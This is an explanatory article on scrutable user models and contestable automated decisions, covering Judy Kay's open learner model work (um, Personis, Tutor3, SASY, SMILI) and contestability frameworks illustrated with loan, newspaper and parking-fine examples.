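# Scrutable user models and contestable decisions: control, agency and reflection as design goals for automated inference

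## User models, automated decisions and the three design goals

Many computer systems rely on a user model, which is the information a system holds or infers about one person and uses to treat that person differently. In teaching systems, it is usually called a learner model. A tutoring program picks the next exercise from an estimate of what the pupil already knows. A music service uses its model to pick songs, and a bank's software uses one to score loan applications. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, observed that designers had traditionally worked from a model of one typical user, and argued that people often vary too much for that to be enough.

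A user model may include information the person stated, such as an age or a home town. The rest is inference, meaning conclusions a system draws about the person from data. People generally know what they typed into a form but are much less likely to know what a program concluded from it.

Two groups of researchers have asked what people should be able to do about the inferences and decisions that automated systems make about them. One group wants scrutable user models, which let people see what a system holds about them, why, and how to change it. The other works on contestability and wants people to be able to challenge decisions made by a system or by an institution using it.

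### Jane's newspaper

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, introduced the problem with an invented newspaper reader in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), published in *Human Computer Interaction*, a special issue of the European research magazine ERCIM News. The reader, Jane, opens Mynews, an electronic newspaper that should select the items most likely to interest her. The day's headlines are about a wife who has caught out a politician, a new film about Flipper the dolphin, and the Sydney Symphony Orchestra's release of a prelude by Carr-Boyd.

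Jane wants to know how Mynews decided that she would care about a Flipper film or about Carr-Boyd, and who Carr-Boyd is. She also wants to know how she can tell the newspaper that she was pleased to hear about the film. She wonders why she got the story about the politician, and why she got it now, in the middle of a national election campaign. She also asks where the unemployment figures due out today are.

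Kay sorted these questions by what it would take to answer them. The two about Flipper and Carr-Boyd as interests concern what the user model contains. Asking who Carr-Boyd is only requires explaining a term. Telling the newspaper that she was pleased involves control over the model. The last three questions involve both the model and the mechanisms that run Mynews.

Kay's Flipper example shows how to separate those mechanisms into data, an inference, a rule and a decision. For the data, Kay supposes that Jane has rated several Flipper films and other children's films about animals, mostly very highly, and has ordered more of them from an online service that passes on its records. The system infers from this data that Jane likes such films. The system then applies a rule to the inference, perhaps one that includes any film story for which her estimated interest exceeds a threshold. The resulting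 decision is to include Flipper in her headlines this morning.

Jane could object at any of these four points. If her brother uses her account, the data about her are wrong. If she ordered the films for a niece, the data are accurate but the inference is wrong. Or she may love dolphins and still think the rule is a poor one because it lets a film release displace the unemployment figures a week before she votes.

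Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the same chain in symbols for decisions such as loans. Let x stand for the facts about an applicant, p(x) for the probability that someone with those facts will repay, and τ for a threshold that the lender sets. The lender approves the loan if p(x) > τ and refuses it otherwise. In practice the lender has only a file that may contain errors and a trained model's estimate of the probability, so the paper uses separate symbols for the true and the available versions of x and p. The threshold has only one symbol because it has no true value to estimate; it expresses how much risk of a wrong answer the lender has chosen to accept.

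A lender can refuse many people who would have repaid, even when its files are correct, its estimates are perfect and it follows its rule. Suppose the threshold for approval is a 0.8 probability of repayment, and a hundred applicants each have a true probability of 0.75. The lender refuses all of them, although about seventy-five would have repaid.

Questioning a model therefore differs from questioning a decision. Someone who questions a model disputes the data or the inference, and correcting either affects what the system does next. Questioning a decision means disputing one outcome, on any of the four grounds, and wanting it undone. If Jane deletes her interest in animal films, tomorrow's headlines change, but she has still missed today's unemployment figures. Similarly, a loan applicant who gets a salary figure corrected has no loan until somebody runs the application again. Conversely,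 a bank may grant the loan on review but leave the wrong figure on file.

Real systems do not always divide so neatly. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour* (Cheverst, Byun and colleagues, 2005) describes an office system that recorded temperature, noise, light and other conditions, and learned when the occupant liked to have the fan on. The system stored its inferences as IF-THEN rules in the user model, where the occupant could read and override them, so the inference and the rule were the same object. Rezk, Simkute and colleagues, writing about personalised journalism, describe curation as a process that editors, recommender systems and readers' own actions all influence, so Jane's unemployment story might be missing for reasons unrelated to her user model.

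### Control, agency and reflection

Control is a person's ability to affect what information a system holds about them or what it does to them. Actual control is the measurable effect of the person's action. If Jane turns down her interest in children's films, for example, researchers can count how many stories about them disappear. Felt control is how much control she reports having, usually in a questionnaire. A slider connected to nothing could increase felt control without increasing actual control. A system that adjusts to every click without telling Jane gives her a good deal of influence that she may never notice.

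The early literature tended to conflate feeling in control with actually having an effect. Kay's strongest reason for scrutability was that users should be able to "feel in control". *How to give the user a sense of control*, another University of Sydney paper, evaluated a teaching system called Tutor3, but it examined whether participants understood how the material adapted to them and how to change their user model to steer it. Generally they did, though the evaluation also found serious difficulties. Understanding how a control works is different from both feeling in control and having an effect, so it needs to be tested separately.

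People can control what a system does without seeing the model behind it. Cheverst and colleagues plotted control and scrutability as separate dimensions and placed their own office system high on both. The Adaptive House, a home in Colorado with more than 75 sensors, learned to run its lights in a way that its occupants could neither inspect nor explicitly influence. A third project, House_n, lit a tiny lamp on a window when it was time to open it but left the inhabitant to open it, which preserved control over the window. But the project's designer, Stephen Intille, warned that the algorithm behind such advice could be complex enough to seem like "unexplainable intelligence".

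Agency is the capacity to act on one's own aims, but researchers use the word inconsistently. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Roudaut and colleagues (2023) reviewed thirty years of research on human-computer interaction and found writers using "agency" and "autonomy" for anything from a sense of control to material independence to identity. "Sense of agency" is a narrower term for the experience of causing an outcome, which is closer to felt control than to agency itself.

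Suppose Jane's aim this month is to decide how to vote. Twenty sliders for film genres would give her plenty of actual control but do almost nothing for that aim. If she gives up on Mynews and buys an ordinary newspaper, she acts on her aim without changing the model. Switching is easy for a newspaper reader but often much harder for someone rejected by an employer's or a lender's software. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, locate the threat to agency in such cases and treat the ability to contest a decision as central to restoring it.

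Reflection is deliberate thought about one's own knowledge, behaviour or aims, prompted here by seeing what a system has inferred. Suppose a Mynews page lists Jane's interest in scandal as high and her interest in economic policy as low. She may wonder whether that is true, and whether she likes it. The page could prompt these thoughts even if it had no controls. A thumbs-up icon, by contrast, gives Jane some control without requiring her to reflect.

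One field experiment shows that the difference can affect results. *Personalization revisited* (2015) describes a website on which owners of Fitbit activity trackers could customise an exercise plan or accept one the system had tailored for them. Some also got help reflecting on their goals as they set up the plan, and over two weeks this group increased its daily average by 2,425 steps. Without the help, people either set easy goals or failed to carry out the system's plan, and their step counts did not change. The experiment measured walking over a short period, so it is better evidence that a choice of plan achieved little by itself than of how deeply anyone reflected.

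### From viewing to contesting

Writers on these subjects use several terms for what can happen between a person and a system. The terms differ in what the person gets, but writers often use them interchangeably.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | The person sees the model but cannot alter it | A pupil looks at bars showing how well a tutoring program rates each of their skills |
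| Editing | The person changes an entry directly | Jane sets her interest in children's films to zero |
| Negotiating | Person and system each put forward a view, and the entry changes if the evidence supports it | A pupil claims to know fractions, and the program raises its estimate after two correct answers |
| Explaining | The system gives grounds for an entry or an outcome | Mynews lists the film ratings that led to the Flipper story |
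| Appealing | The person asks for a fresh decision on the same case | A loan applicant points out a wrong salary on file and asks the bank to decide again |
| Recourse | The person changes something about themselves to get a different result next time | A job applicant completes another internship and reapplies |
| Contesting | The person disputes the decision or the way the system reaches it | A loan applicant objects that the bank counted the neighbourhood's default rate against them |

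Viewing, editing and negotiating appear mostly in work on learner models. In *Learner Control*, a survey of teaching systems, Kay also proposed a playful kind of editing, in which a learner could temporarily make the model describe a far more knowledgeable student, watch how the program's teaching changed, and then undo the edit.

Recourse and contesting are easy to confuse because both can lead to a better result for the same person. Recourse is what a person could change about themselves to get a different decision next time, assuming the present decision is correct. Huang and Grote call it forward-looking and cooperative. Contesting means challenging a decision already made because the person suspects something is wrong with it, and it sets them against the institution. The two also require different information. A job applicant who learns that they would have got an interview if they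 were three years younger can't use that as advice, but it could be very useful as grounds for a complaint of age discrimination.

Contestability is the quality of a decision system that lets people dispute its decisions or workings and obliges someone to respond. Huang and Grote define it more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, partly to separate complaints about one decision from the question of whether the model should be used at all. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, hold that it also requires ways to bring a challenge and a process for reviewing it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the procedural side as "a credible second look", meaning a visible way to challenge, a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and an explanation and remedy that make sense. The broader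 definition is more convincing, because even excellent evidence of a mistake does an applicant little good if nobody has to read it. Mynews could likewise open every rating and rule to Jane and still not be contestable if nobody had to respond to her objections.

### Two literatures

Scrutable models grew out of tutoring systems. In the standard design of the late 1980s, as Kay recounts, the student model was one of four parts, alongside the interface, the subject expertise and the teaching expertise, and was meant for the program's use. John Self in 1988, and Susan Bull and Helen Pain in 1995, were among those who explored opening it to the student, partly as an aid to reflection. Contestability came later and has separate origins. Lyons and colleagues trace one strand to Hirsch and colleagues, who in 2017 designed software for assessing psychotherapists and wanted the therapists to be able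 to correct errors and record disagreement. Another strand comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and includes a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Researchers on contestability call the people about whom a system makes or helps to make a decision "decision subjects", because a loan applicant, for example, may never use the software. The meaning of contestability remains unsettled. When Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics principles, they found agreement that contestability protects individuals, but not on what it consists of.

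The two traditions disagree about where a person's effort does most good. Advocates of scrutable models would have people correct the record before it does harm, which assumes that the record on display is the one the system uses, that people will look at it, and that their changes make it more accurate. Kay expected learners to leave the controls alone for long periods, and conceded that some would not want them. Advocates of contestability would have people challenge a decision after it is made and put a duty on whoever made it, so their approach depends heavily on whether challenges succeed. Sceptics of both doubt that individuals, each seeing only their own case, can keep a large system in order, and suspect that controls may make people feel powerful while changing little. The reflective view fits awkwardly with all of these because it does not require the model to be accurate. On that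 view, a learner model that is wrong about a pupil still succeeds if it makes the pupil think, whereas someone refused a loan because of a wrong record is complaining about the error itself.

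## The case for letting people inspect and correct the model

Judy Kay spent much of the 1990s building software that could answer questions like Jane's. Kay's *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (1995) describes a set of tools that developers could combine to build user models for different programs. It reports two substantial uses: a group of coaching programs that helped people learn more about their text editor, and a film adviser that modelled the viewer's tastes to filter a database of movies. Kay called such programs cooperative partly because they could help people understand their own user models, and um included viewing tools that helped people make sure those models were correct. The coaching experiments linked the user model to people learning more, but that link does not separate the benefit of seeing the model from the benefit of being coached.

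Many tutoring systems of the time had a "skillometer", a row of bars showing the system's estimate of the learner's progress on each skill, but did not show how the system had reached those estimates. In *Learner Control*, Kay called the skillometer a good first step because it showed learners what the system was trying to teach and how they stood against its standards. But it belonged to a single teaching program, had to fit into a corner of the screen, and gave only limited access to the underlying model.

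### Kay's reasons

Kay first argues that it makes little sense for a teaching system to expect learners to take responsibility for their own learning while making them put up with an incomprehensible program that manages it. Most of the reasons that follow would apply equally to a newspaper or a shop.

The model holds personal information, so the person it describes should be able to access and control it. Kay treats this argument as independent of any gain in learning. She considers the learner model the one part of a teaching system where control is essential, because it may last a long time and many programs may use it. No experiment could overturn this argument, because someone who thinks people are entitled to see their records will still think so even if hardly anyone looks.

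The argument about errors is more practical, and researchers can test it. Critics of adaptive software complained that it inferred too much from too little, as Mynews would if it took Jane's present for her niece as a sign of Jane's own taste. The person modelled often knows the missing fact and can supply it in seconds, while a program might need months of further data to work it out. People can also be wrong about themselves, so their corrections may not always make a model more accurate.

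Kay also expected openness to make programmers more accountable for what they put in the model, since they would know that learners could read it. A developer might hesitate, for instance, to add an attribute called "laziness" inferred from login times. Kay offers no evidence for this effect, but it is plausible, and it would protect even people who never open their models.

Another reason is that complex systems are better when people can understand them. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* argues that an electronic teacher should be able to explain what actually caused its actions, so that the learner stays in control of the machine.

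Finally, an open model may help people learn by supporting reflection and planning. Kay later extended this argument beyond the classroom, suggesting that a model built from what somebody did over several years could make it harder for them to deceive themselves about their own behaviour. She also suggested that people would more readily share their models with other programs or teammates if they knew what the entries meant and how others would use them.

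Kay acknowledged the drawbacks of such controls. Software is hard enough to build without them, and companies tend to put their effort into bright, animated displays that sell. The controls also add to the learner's mental load and may distract from the learning they are supposed to help. For someone who never uses them, they are "bloatware". Kay still held that they should be available whenever someone chose to use them, perhaps to reflect at the end of a piece of work. Designers therefore have to make them usable for people who have forgotten how they work.

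### Keeping the evidence

A program that keeps only its latest estimate cannot explain it. Suppose a film service stores Jane's interest in musicals as 0.7 and later replaces that with 0.4. Jane can see the new number, and perhaps change it, but nobody can tell her why it fell, because the service has discarded the old value and whatever prompted the change. Early teaching systems often discarded information because storage was scarce, and a model that lasted beyond one session might hold only an average of the learner's most recent results.

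Kay's alternative was to keep the evidence and delay drawing a conclusion. Its two operations are accretion, which collects evidence, and resolution, which turns evidence into a value. The documentation for Personis, a later user-modelling framework built on the same plan, explains both.

The model is a tree whose branches are contexts and whose leaves are components. Each component represents one thing about the person, such as a preference, belief, goal or current location. A program adds information by performing a "tell" operation on the relevant component. The model appends the new item to that component's list, along with the time, the program's registered name and the type of evidence, and leaves earlier items unchanged.

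The type records how the evidence came about. The person may have stated it, or a program may have observed their behaviour. It may be a guess based on a stereotype, such as an assumption about what computer science students know, or an inference from other parts of the model. The last type covers what the machine has told the person. A tutoring program that has just explained a fact has some reason to think the pupil knows it, and should avoid explaining it again in any case.

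The component has no value until a program needs one and performs an "ask". A filter first takes out any evidence which that program has no permission to use. A resolver, meaning a function that interprets evidence, then turns the remainder into an answer. The program can specify a resolver from a permitted set or accept the default. In symbols, let E(t) be all the evidence that a component had received by time t, F the filter for the program that asks, and R the resolver. The value is then

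v = R(F(E(t))).

Anyone who wants to know why v has the value it does can inspect the evidence, the filter and the resolver separately. Because the model keeps E(t) for every past t, it can also reconstruct what a program would have inferred last May.

Resolvers may differ only in how much detail they give. From the same sensor readings, one could place a person in room 123, another "at work" and a third at a latitude and longitude. Resolvers can also contradict each other, and the developers of Personis welcomed this: "Embrace inconsistency, multiple interpretations!"

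### One dislike and four purchases

An invented example shows how much the conclusions of two resolvers can differ. On 3 March, Jane states on an online film shop's form that she dislikes musicals. She then buys four musicals, on 12 April, 2 May, 19 June and 8 August. The component for her interest in musicals now holds one statement and four observations.

One resolver uses a person's most recent statement and considers behaviour only if there is no statement. A second keeps a tally, adding one for each item that suggests liking and subtracting one for each item that suggests dislike. On 15 August, the first resolver's result is that Jane dislikes musicals, while the second's is that she likes them, because the tally is −1 + 4 = +3. If Jane asks for the results as of 1 April, both resolvers show that she dislikes musicals. By 20 April the tally is zero, so the second resolver gives no conclusion,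 and from 2 May the two results conflict.

Both resolvers have applied their own rules correctly. The one that favours statements is right about Jane's taste if she bought the films for her father, and the tally is right if she saw a good production in April and changed her mind. The better choice also depends on the program's purpose. A shop that wants to predict Jane's next purchase should probably count the purchases, whoever they were for, while a program that chooses a film for her to watch tonight should rely on them less.

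Jane can settle the matter in either direction without erasing anything. If the films were presents, she can stop the program from using purchases as evidence. The tally then falls to −1, and both resolvers report a dislike. If her taste has changed, she can add a new statement that she likes musicals. This becomes the most recent statement and raises the tally to +4, so both resolvers report a liking.

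People can intervene at several other points in the process, and each involves a different question and a different way to change the result.

| Step | What the person can inspect | What the person can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Which programs supply evidence, and of what types | Which sources and types the model accepts |
| Storing | Each item, with its source and date, and the meaning of the component | The evidence, by adding a statement of their own |
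| Releasing | Which programs can read which components | Which components and types of evidence each program receives |
| Resolving | Which resolver a program uses and the value it returns | Which resolvers the program may use |

Kay's group built some of these controls into working systems. One of them, a workplace teaching program called JITT, showed employees a skillometer for the concepts in each of their work processes. A link beside each bar led to the evidence and an explanation of how the program had interpreted it. Employees could change the resolver, the part of the program that interpreted the evidence, if they thought some class of evidence should count for less.

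Recording the type of evidence also helps with the worry that people will fill their models with flattering falsehoods. Kay accepted that risk, but wanted to keep what learners volunteer distinguishable from what a program observes as they solve problems. If a pupil falsely claimed to have mastered fractions, the claim would not affect a program that used only test answers to decide whether they were ready for algebra. Kay thought designers had "no choice but to trust the learner with control", since learning depends on the learner's cooperation anyway.

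The scheme has weaknesses. A resolver can be as sophisticated as its designer likes, and if it is a large statistical model, Jane could read all five items and still not understand how it used them to produce the answer. Keeping every item so that the system can explain its answers later can also conflict with Kay's first reason for access, because someone who wants control over personal information may want the shop to delete its record of the musicals altogether. As late as 2006, Kay listed deletion, privacy and security among the problems that her group had still to work out.

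Kay and Kummerfeld (2012), in *Creating personalized systems that people can scrutinize and control*, extended this work from teaching to personalised systems in general. They noted that a system can interpret the same learning data against different standards of mastery. For example, a pupil who gets seven out of ten answers right has mastered the topic if the standard is 60 per cent, but not if it is 80. They also favoured designing the interface for viewing a model alongside the model's representation and reasoning. A designer who leaves the interface until last may find that the model contains nothing a person could read.

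### Finding the way around a large model

Five items about musicals fit easily on a screen, but a model of someone's schooling, work and health over many years would not. Kay argued that people would need several kinds of help with a model that large.

An overview gives users a rough idea of the whole model, and more detailed tools let them examine a particular part. Kay's group built a display that could show up to 700 concepts at once. A later version arranged them by an ontology, a map of how the concepts in a subject relate. The ontology also let the program combine evidence about small skills into an estimate for a broader one, so a student could start with the broad estimate and work down to the smaller skills.

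People may also need an explanation of the terms in their model. Kay's example is a learner who explores a model of their mathematics and finds an entry for "minuend", the number from which another is subtracted. A learner who does not know the word cannot judge whether the entry is accurate, let alone correct it. Kay thought this could be a serious difficulty, because learner models often have to represent ideas that are not yet part of the learner's vocabulary. It may be worse in teaching than elsewhere, since a learner model is supposed to record the gaps in a learner's knowledge.

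Kay's temporary what-if edits instead help people understand how the model's values affect the program. Most people learn very little from reading an entry such as "knowledge of loops: 0.6", but someone who raises it to 0.9 and sees the program skip two exercises learns what the number does. The undo step matters because a learner who forgot to restore the real values would keep getting lessons based on the temporary ones.

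### From the model to the page

Even a person who understands every entry in the model may not know how the system uses it. Kay pointed out that people who learn that a program has adapted a screen to them naturally wonder what a different user would see and whether they are missing something, but they can't find out from the model alone.

Kay and her Sydney colleague Marek Czarkowski explored this in a series of teaching systems. *Bringing Scrutability to Adaptive Hypertext Teaching* (2000) describes an early one, ADAPT-Tutor, which let learners find out how the program had adapted a document and control the adaptation by changing their student model. Its successor, Tutor3, showed the adaptation much more fully.

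A course in Tutor3 begins with questions, such as whether the student mainly wants to learn the material or revise it, how many examples they want, and whether they are interested in historical background. The answers make up the entire student model. The course author marks some fragments of text with the answers a student must have given to see them, and Tutor3 includes only the marked fragments that match when it assembles each page.

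Every page that Tutor3 has changed in this way has a link at the bottom labelled "How was this page adapted to you?" Clicking it opens a list of the questions that affected the page, each with the student's current answer and a link labelled "show me". That link opens a second window showing the page with all its variations. Tutor3 highlights text it included because of the answer in green and text it left out in red. In a Unix course, for example, a student who has chosen to revise sees "revised" highlighted in green in the opening paragraph and "learnt" in red. Moving the mouse over an icon beside either word shows the condition that controls it. If a page contains no adaptation, Tutor3 replaces the link with a note that the page was not adapted.

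The red text shows what Tutor3 would have given someone else, so students can see what a different answer would do without changing their own. If they do want to change an answer, they can open their profile at any time through an icon at the top of the page. *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity* (Czarkowski and Kay, 2006) argues that users have real control because they can always see and change these details. However, some people who tried Tutor3 needed help even to find the link.

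Tutor3 infers nothing about the student, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* acknowledges that this simplicity is a weakness but defends it as a starting point, arguing that it would be unwise to move to more complex models before showing that people can scrutinise a simple one.

A later system, SASY, let people inspect both the user model and how it shaped each page. A panel beside the page lists the parts of the user model that affected it, each with a "Why?" link to the evidence for its value. Another tool highlights the text that SASY included and marks where it left something out. A student can trace a paragraph back to the condition that included it, then to the entry in the user model, and then to the evidence for that entry. In the 2006 doctoral thesis *A scrutable adaptive hypertext*, Czarkowski describes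 this as the first research to go beyond scrutable user models and make the adaptation itself scrutable. The thesis also says that people should be able to use the tools without training and after a long gap, because they are likely to use them only occasionally.

This method depends on a human author writing every fragment and condition. A page of Tutor3 has a handful of variations, each controlled by a simple yes-or-no test that the student can read. The method is much harder to apply to Mynews, where the red text on Jane's front page would be every other story published that day. A system that ranks thousands of stories by combining many signals also has no single condition to show her for each one. Its designers could still let her compare her front page with one for a reader who has no interest in animal films. That would answer her question about what others see, but would explain much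 less about why the pages differ.

### Users and systems that model each other

An older objection to adaptive software is that it may never become stable. In a 1990 book on adaptive interfaces, Browne, Totterdell and Norman called this problem "hunting". While the user tries to learn how the system behaves, the system infers how the user behaves and changes in response, so the user then has something new to learn.

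Suppose Jane sees several election stories on Monday and suspects they are there because she opened one on Sunday. To test this, she opens none. Mynews treats that as a loss of interest and shows her fewer on Tuesday. She misses them and opens every one she can find, so on Wednesday her front page has only election stories. Jane and Mynews have each responded sensibly to the other's last action, but the newspaper is now further from what Jane wants than when she started.

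People do experiment on software in this way. Kay mentions WEST, an early coaching program built around a game, which gave players no control over the teaching. Some players stopped playing the game and made moves only to find out how the program worked.

Kay responds to the objection by arguing that access to the model helps learners appreciate what the system is trying to do. Jane would not need to experiment if she could open the model on Monday, see that a single click accounted for the election stories and say how many she wanted. The model would also be free of the misleading clicks she made only as a test. Kay says only that access "may be useful" here, and the caution is justified, since seeing the model doesn't stop it from changing. Seeing it could even lead Jane to choose stories to make her profile look better.

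Accretion and resolution give a stronger answer than Kay's. If Mynews uses the resolver that favours statements, Jane can state her interest in election news once, and her clicks won't change the value. The drawback is that the value also won't change when her interest fades after polling day, unless she remembers to update it.

### Describing open learner models

By the mid-2000s there were enough open learner models (learner models shown to the learner) that researchers had trouble comparing them. In 2007, Kay and Susan Bull, another pioneer of the field, published SMILI ("Student Models that Invite the Learner In"), a framework intended to help researchers systematically describe, compare and criticise one another's designs. Their 2016 revision contains seven questions.

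| Question | What the answer covers |
|---|---|
| What is the context? | How the open model fits into the wider interaction, and how central it is to the interface |
| How did the designers evaluate it? | The studies they carried out |
| Why open the model? | The purposes, such as accuracy, reflection, navigation or the learner's right to see personal data |
| What is open? | All of the model or part of it, including its uncertainty, its past states and the sources of its evidence |
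| How do people see it? | Text or graphics, the level of detail, and whether they can only look or can also edit or negotiate |
| Who controls access? | Whether the learner or the system starts the viewing, and how much say each has |
| Who is it for? | Learners, classmates, teachers, parents or institutions |

The full framework sets the purposes against the other elements in a grid, which shows that Kay's reasons for opening the model call for different degrees of openness. Respecting the learner's right to personal data requires opening the whole model, but Bull and Kay thought that a selection would do for most other purposes. A teaching program that displays skill bars might therefore support reflection very well and still not satisfy the right of access, so designers who cite both reasons for the same display need to check that it meets both.

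Bull and Kay illustrated such a comparison with two related systems. The Next-TELL learner model combined data from several teaching programs and let students and teachers add their own assessments. A successor, LEA's Box, kept most of its features but also let the student negotiate over an entry. In the grid, LEA's Box therefore has a stronger emphasis on accuracy, control and trust in the model, and differs in who can start a discussion about an entry.

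In the 2016 revision, Bull and Kay also reported that hardly anyone had used SMILI as they had hoped. They went through the 154 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the original and sorted them by theme. Most cited it to acknowledge that the framework existed, as a review of the field or for its list of purposes, and did not use it to describe a system. Bull and Kay considered several explanations: the framework was too complicated, designers had never thought about some of its elements, journals left too little space for such a long description, or it didn't cover what authors wanted to report. They thought lack of space was a likely reason, because some doctoral students had used the framework in their theses, and Bull and Kay had themselves cut it down to fit a book chapter. They responded with a shorter version that records only the elements relevant to a particular system.

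Their review relied on titles and abstracts, so it would have missed designers who consulted the framework while building a system but never mentioned it. Even so, researchers kept describing open learner models in their own ways. When one study finds that an open model helped students and another that it did not, readers often have to work out from scattered details whether both groups could see the same things or do anything about them.

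## The case for letting people contest the decision

Correcting a user model does not undo a refused loan, a withdrawn benefit or a fine. Organisations with power over the person affected make these decisions, and usually only the same organisation or a body above it can reverse them. Supporters of contestability therefore concentrate on the procedure for challenging decisions.

Lyons and colleagues drew the steps of such a procedure from submissions on Australia's AI ethics principles. People have to find out that an organisation has made a decision about them and that they can challenge it. They need an explanation good enough to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and then a clear route to a reviewer. The reviewer decides, the person receives the decision, and the process may repeat until there is nobody left to ask. One missing step can stop the process. Lyons and colleagues cite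 a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation. Many had difficulties. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that they never got an answer.

### Who contests what

Psychotherapy software that Hirsch and colleagues presented in 2017 gave researchers an early example to work from in their designs. *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018) describes how the tool, CORE-MI, rates a session of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The software counts the counsellor's open questions and reflections of the client's words as following the method, and confrontation and unsolicited advice as departing from it. One score is the ratio between the two. A counsellor with 24 remarks that follow the method and 6 that depart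 from it has a ratio of four to one. If the software mistakes three reflections for advice, the ratio falls to 21 to 9, or about 2.3 to one.

A manager who saw only the ratio would not know about the three mistakes. The 2017 paper warned that clinics might use the software as a "blunt assessment tool". To guard against this, it proposed that therapists be able to trace a summary score back to the individual labels and ask questions about it. It also proposed that developers introduce the tool in phases, train its users and watch for harmful patterns across many sessions. These measures make errors easier to find, but the clinic's rules still determine whether a manager has to respond to a therapist's objection.

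In *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter that first appeared as a 2019 paper, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli applied the idea to professionals who use predictive software on other people's cases. Their main example is lawyers who use it to find relevant documents during litigation. They argue that transparency and explanation are too weak for this purpose. Experts could inspect the rules of older expert systems, but machine learning derives its rules from data, often in a form that nobody can read, and the rules may change over time. A model that sorts patients by their risk of breast cancer might use 500 features, and a doctor would learn very little from a list of them.

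Mulligan and colleagues would instead let the doctor question the model during use. The doctor could ask why the model rated this patient high risk rather than medium, change an input to see what happens, and correct the model where it is wrong. Professionals would also set thresholds themselves instead of accepting a default. Mulligan and colleagues consider appeals a poor substitute because they happen afterwards and outside the system. But their proposal gives the power to object to the doctor, not to the patient the prediction describes. If a busy doctor accepts every result, the patient gains nothing from that power.

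European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada argued that it was unclear whether this right covered only decisions with no human involvement or all those that automated processing effectively shapes. Even if the law were clear, he added, people might lack the information to use the right, or the human reviewer might introduce new biases. Almada proposed "contestability by design", which makes the ability to contest decisions a requirement at every stage of a system's life. A representative sample of the people affected would help design the system, so that they could object to its data or rules before it made any decisions.

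| Setting | Who contests | What they contest | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist rating tool | The therapist, who uses the tool and whom it rates | Labels and scores for their own sessions | While using the tool |
| Software for professionals | A lawyer or doctor working on someone else's case | Predictions, thresholds and the model's reasoning | While using the tool |
| Contestability by design | People the system affects, or their representatives | Design choices as well as decisions | From the design stage onwards |
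| Most Australian submissions | The person affected, or someone acting for them | Mainly the decision, though many wanted the grounds to be wider | After the decision |

Changing who can contest a decision also changes whose interests the design protects. The therapist has expertise and a personal stake, the doctor has expertise but a different stake, and a benefit claimant may have a lot at stake but no expertise. Involving representatives early could prevent many bad decisions, but representatives cannot anticipate every case, so individuals still need a way to appeal.

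### An end or a means

Australia's 2019 draft framework made contestability one of its eight core principles, apparently the first such framework to do so. It called for an efficient process to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons and colleagues selected their 65 submissions from the 116 published responses by looking for terms such as "appeal", "contest" or "redress".

Many of these submissions accepted contestability as valuable in itself, and a couple called the ability to challenge important decisions a basic democratic right. On that view, a refused applicant is entitled to a hearing even if hearings rarely change the outcome. Others supported contestability for what it achieves. A joint submission from the Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University said it matters only as far as it contributes to accountability. The Gradient Institute, a research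 body, described it as an opportunity for people to exercise their autonomy, and pointed out that some people have less time, knowledge and money to use it.

The disagreement affects whether an organisation needs an appeals process. If contestability is only a way to achieve transparency, the organisation could publish good explanations instead, but not if contestability is a separate principle. Lyons and colleagues cite a submission that defended contestability as crucial because failing systems can otherwise go undetected for long periods. This is an argument about results, so anyone who relies on it should accept regular audits instead if audits catch more failures.

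Submitters also disagreed about how far the right should extend. Many wanted people to be able to challenge a system's training data, its decision rules or its effects on a group. Several supported class actions, and the Victorian Information Commissioner's office wanted to let people challenge an algorithm that might affect them in future. Most still imagined these challenges going to the complaints departments, ombudsmen and courts that already review human decisions.

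Lyons and colleagues questioned whether those institutions suit the task. A human reviewer can check whether a salary figure is correct, but it is less clear whether they should also examine the model or decide the case again without it. National Australia Bank warned that human reviewers might add bias and reach different results on the same case. The responses came mostly from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what the people most exposed to automated decisions want.

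### A framework and a parking fine

Researchers at Delft University of Technology collected proposals from this literature into a framework of five features for a system and six practices for the people who build and run it. In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) later turned such guidance into an infographic for designers of public systems. One of the group's earlier cases was the camera car, which collects images of a city's streets. A hypothetical version shows what the framework would require.

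Suppose camera cars enforce parking rules. Software reads number plates, checks for permits and sends out fines. Jane stops her van in a permit bay for four minutes to unload a washing machine. A branch hides the sign, a camera car passes, and she gets a fine.

Built-in safeguards limit what the software can do on its own. The city could block any fine where the software has not read the whole plate. It could also run each case through a second system, operated by an outside body, and send it to a human if the two disagree. These checks protect Jane without her having to do anything. They don't help if both systems make the same mistake, and neither may be able to recognise a washing machine.

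Interactive controls let people intervene directly in a decision. They are mainly for the officials who operate the system and can correct or override it, but the framework allows some controls to be open to the people affected. For example, Jane might upload her delivery note before the fine becomes final.

In its explanation, the city has to tell Jane that it has fined her and how she can object. It needs to keep a record of the photograph, the software version and the rules in force at the time, so that someone else can reproduce the decision. The framework also calls for a justification. A notice that the camera recorded her van in the bay at 10.12 explains how the fine came about, and Jane can check the time and place. To argue that the city should not fine people for four-minute deliveries, she needs to know its reasons for fining them.

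Intervention requests are the closest of the five to an ordinary appeal. Jane asks for a human to review the fine, and the reviewer needs the authority to cancel it and more evidence than the software had. A reviewer who looks only at the same photograph will probably reach the same result. Jane should be able to argue her case, with a representative if she wants one, and get an answer to it. People in the same position should be able to act together. If she succeeds, she should get a reversal, a new decision or compensation.

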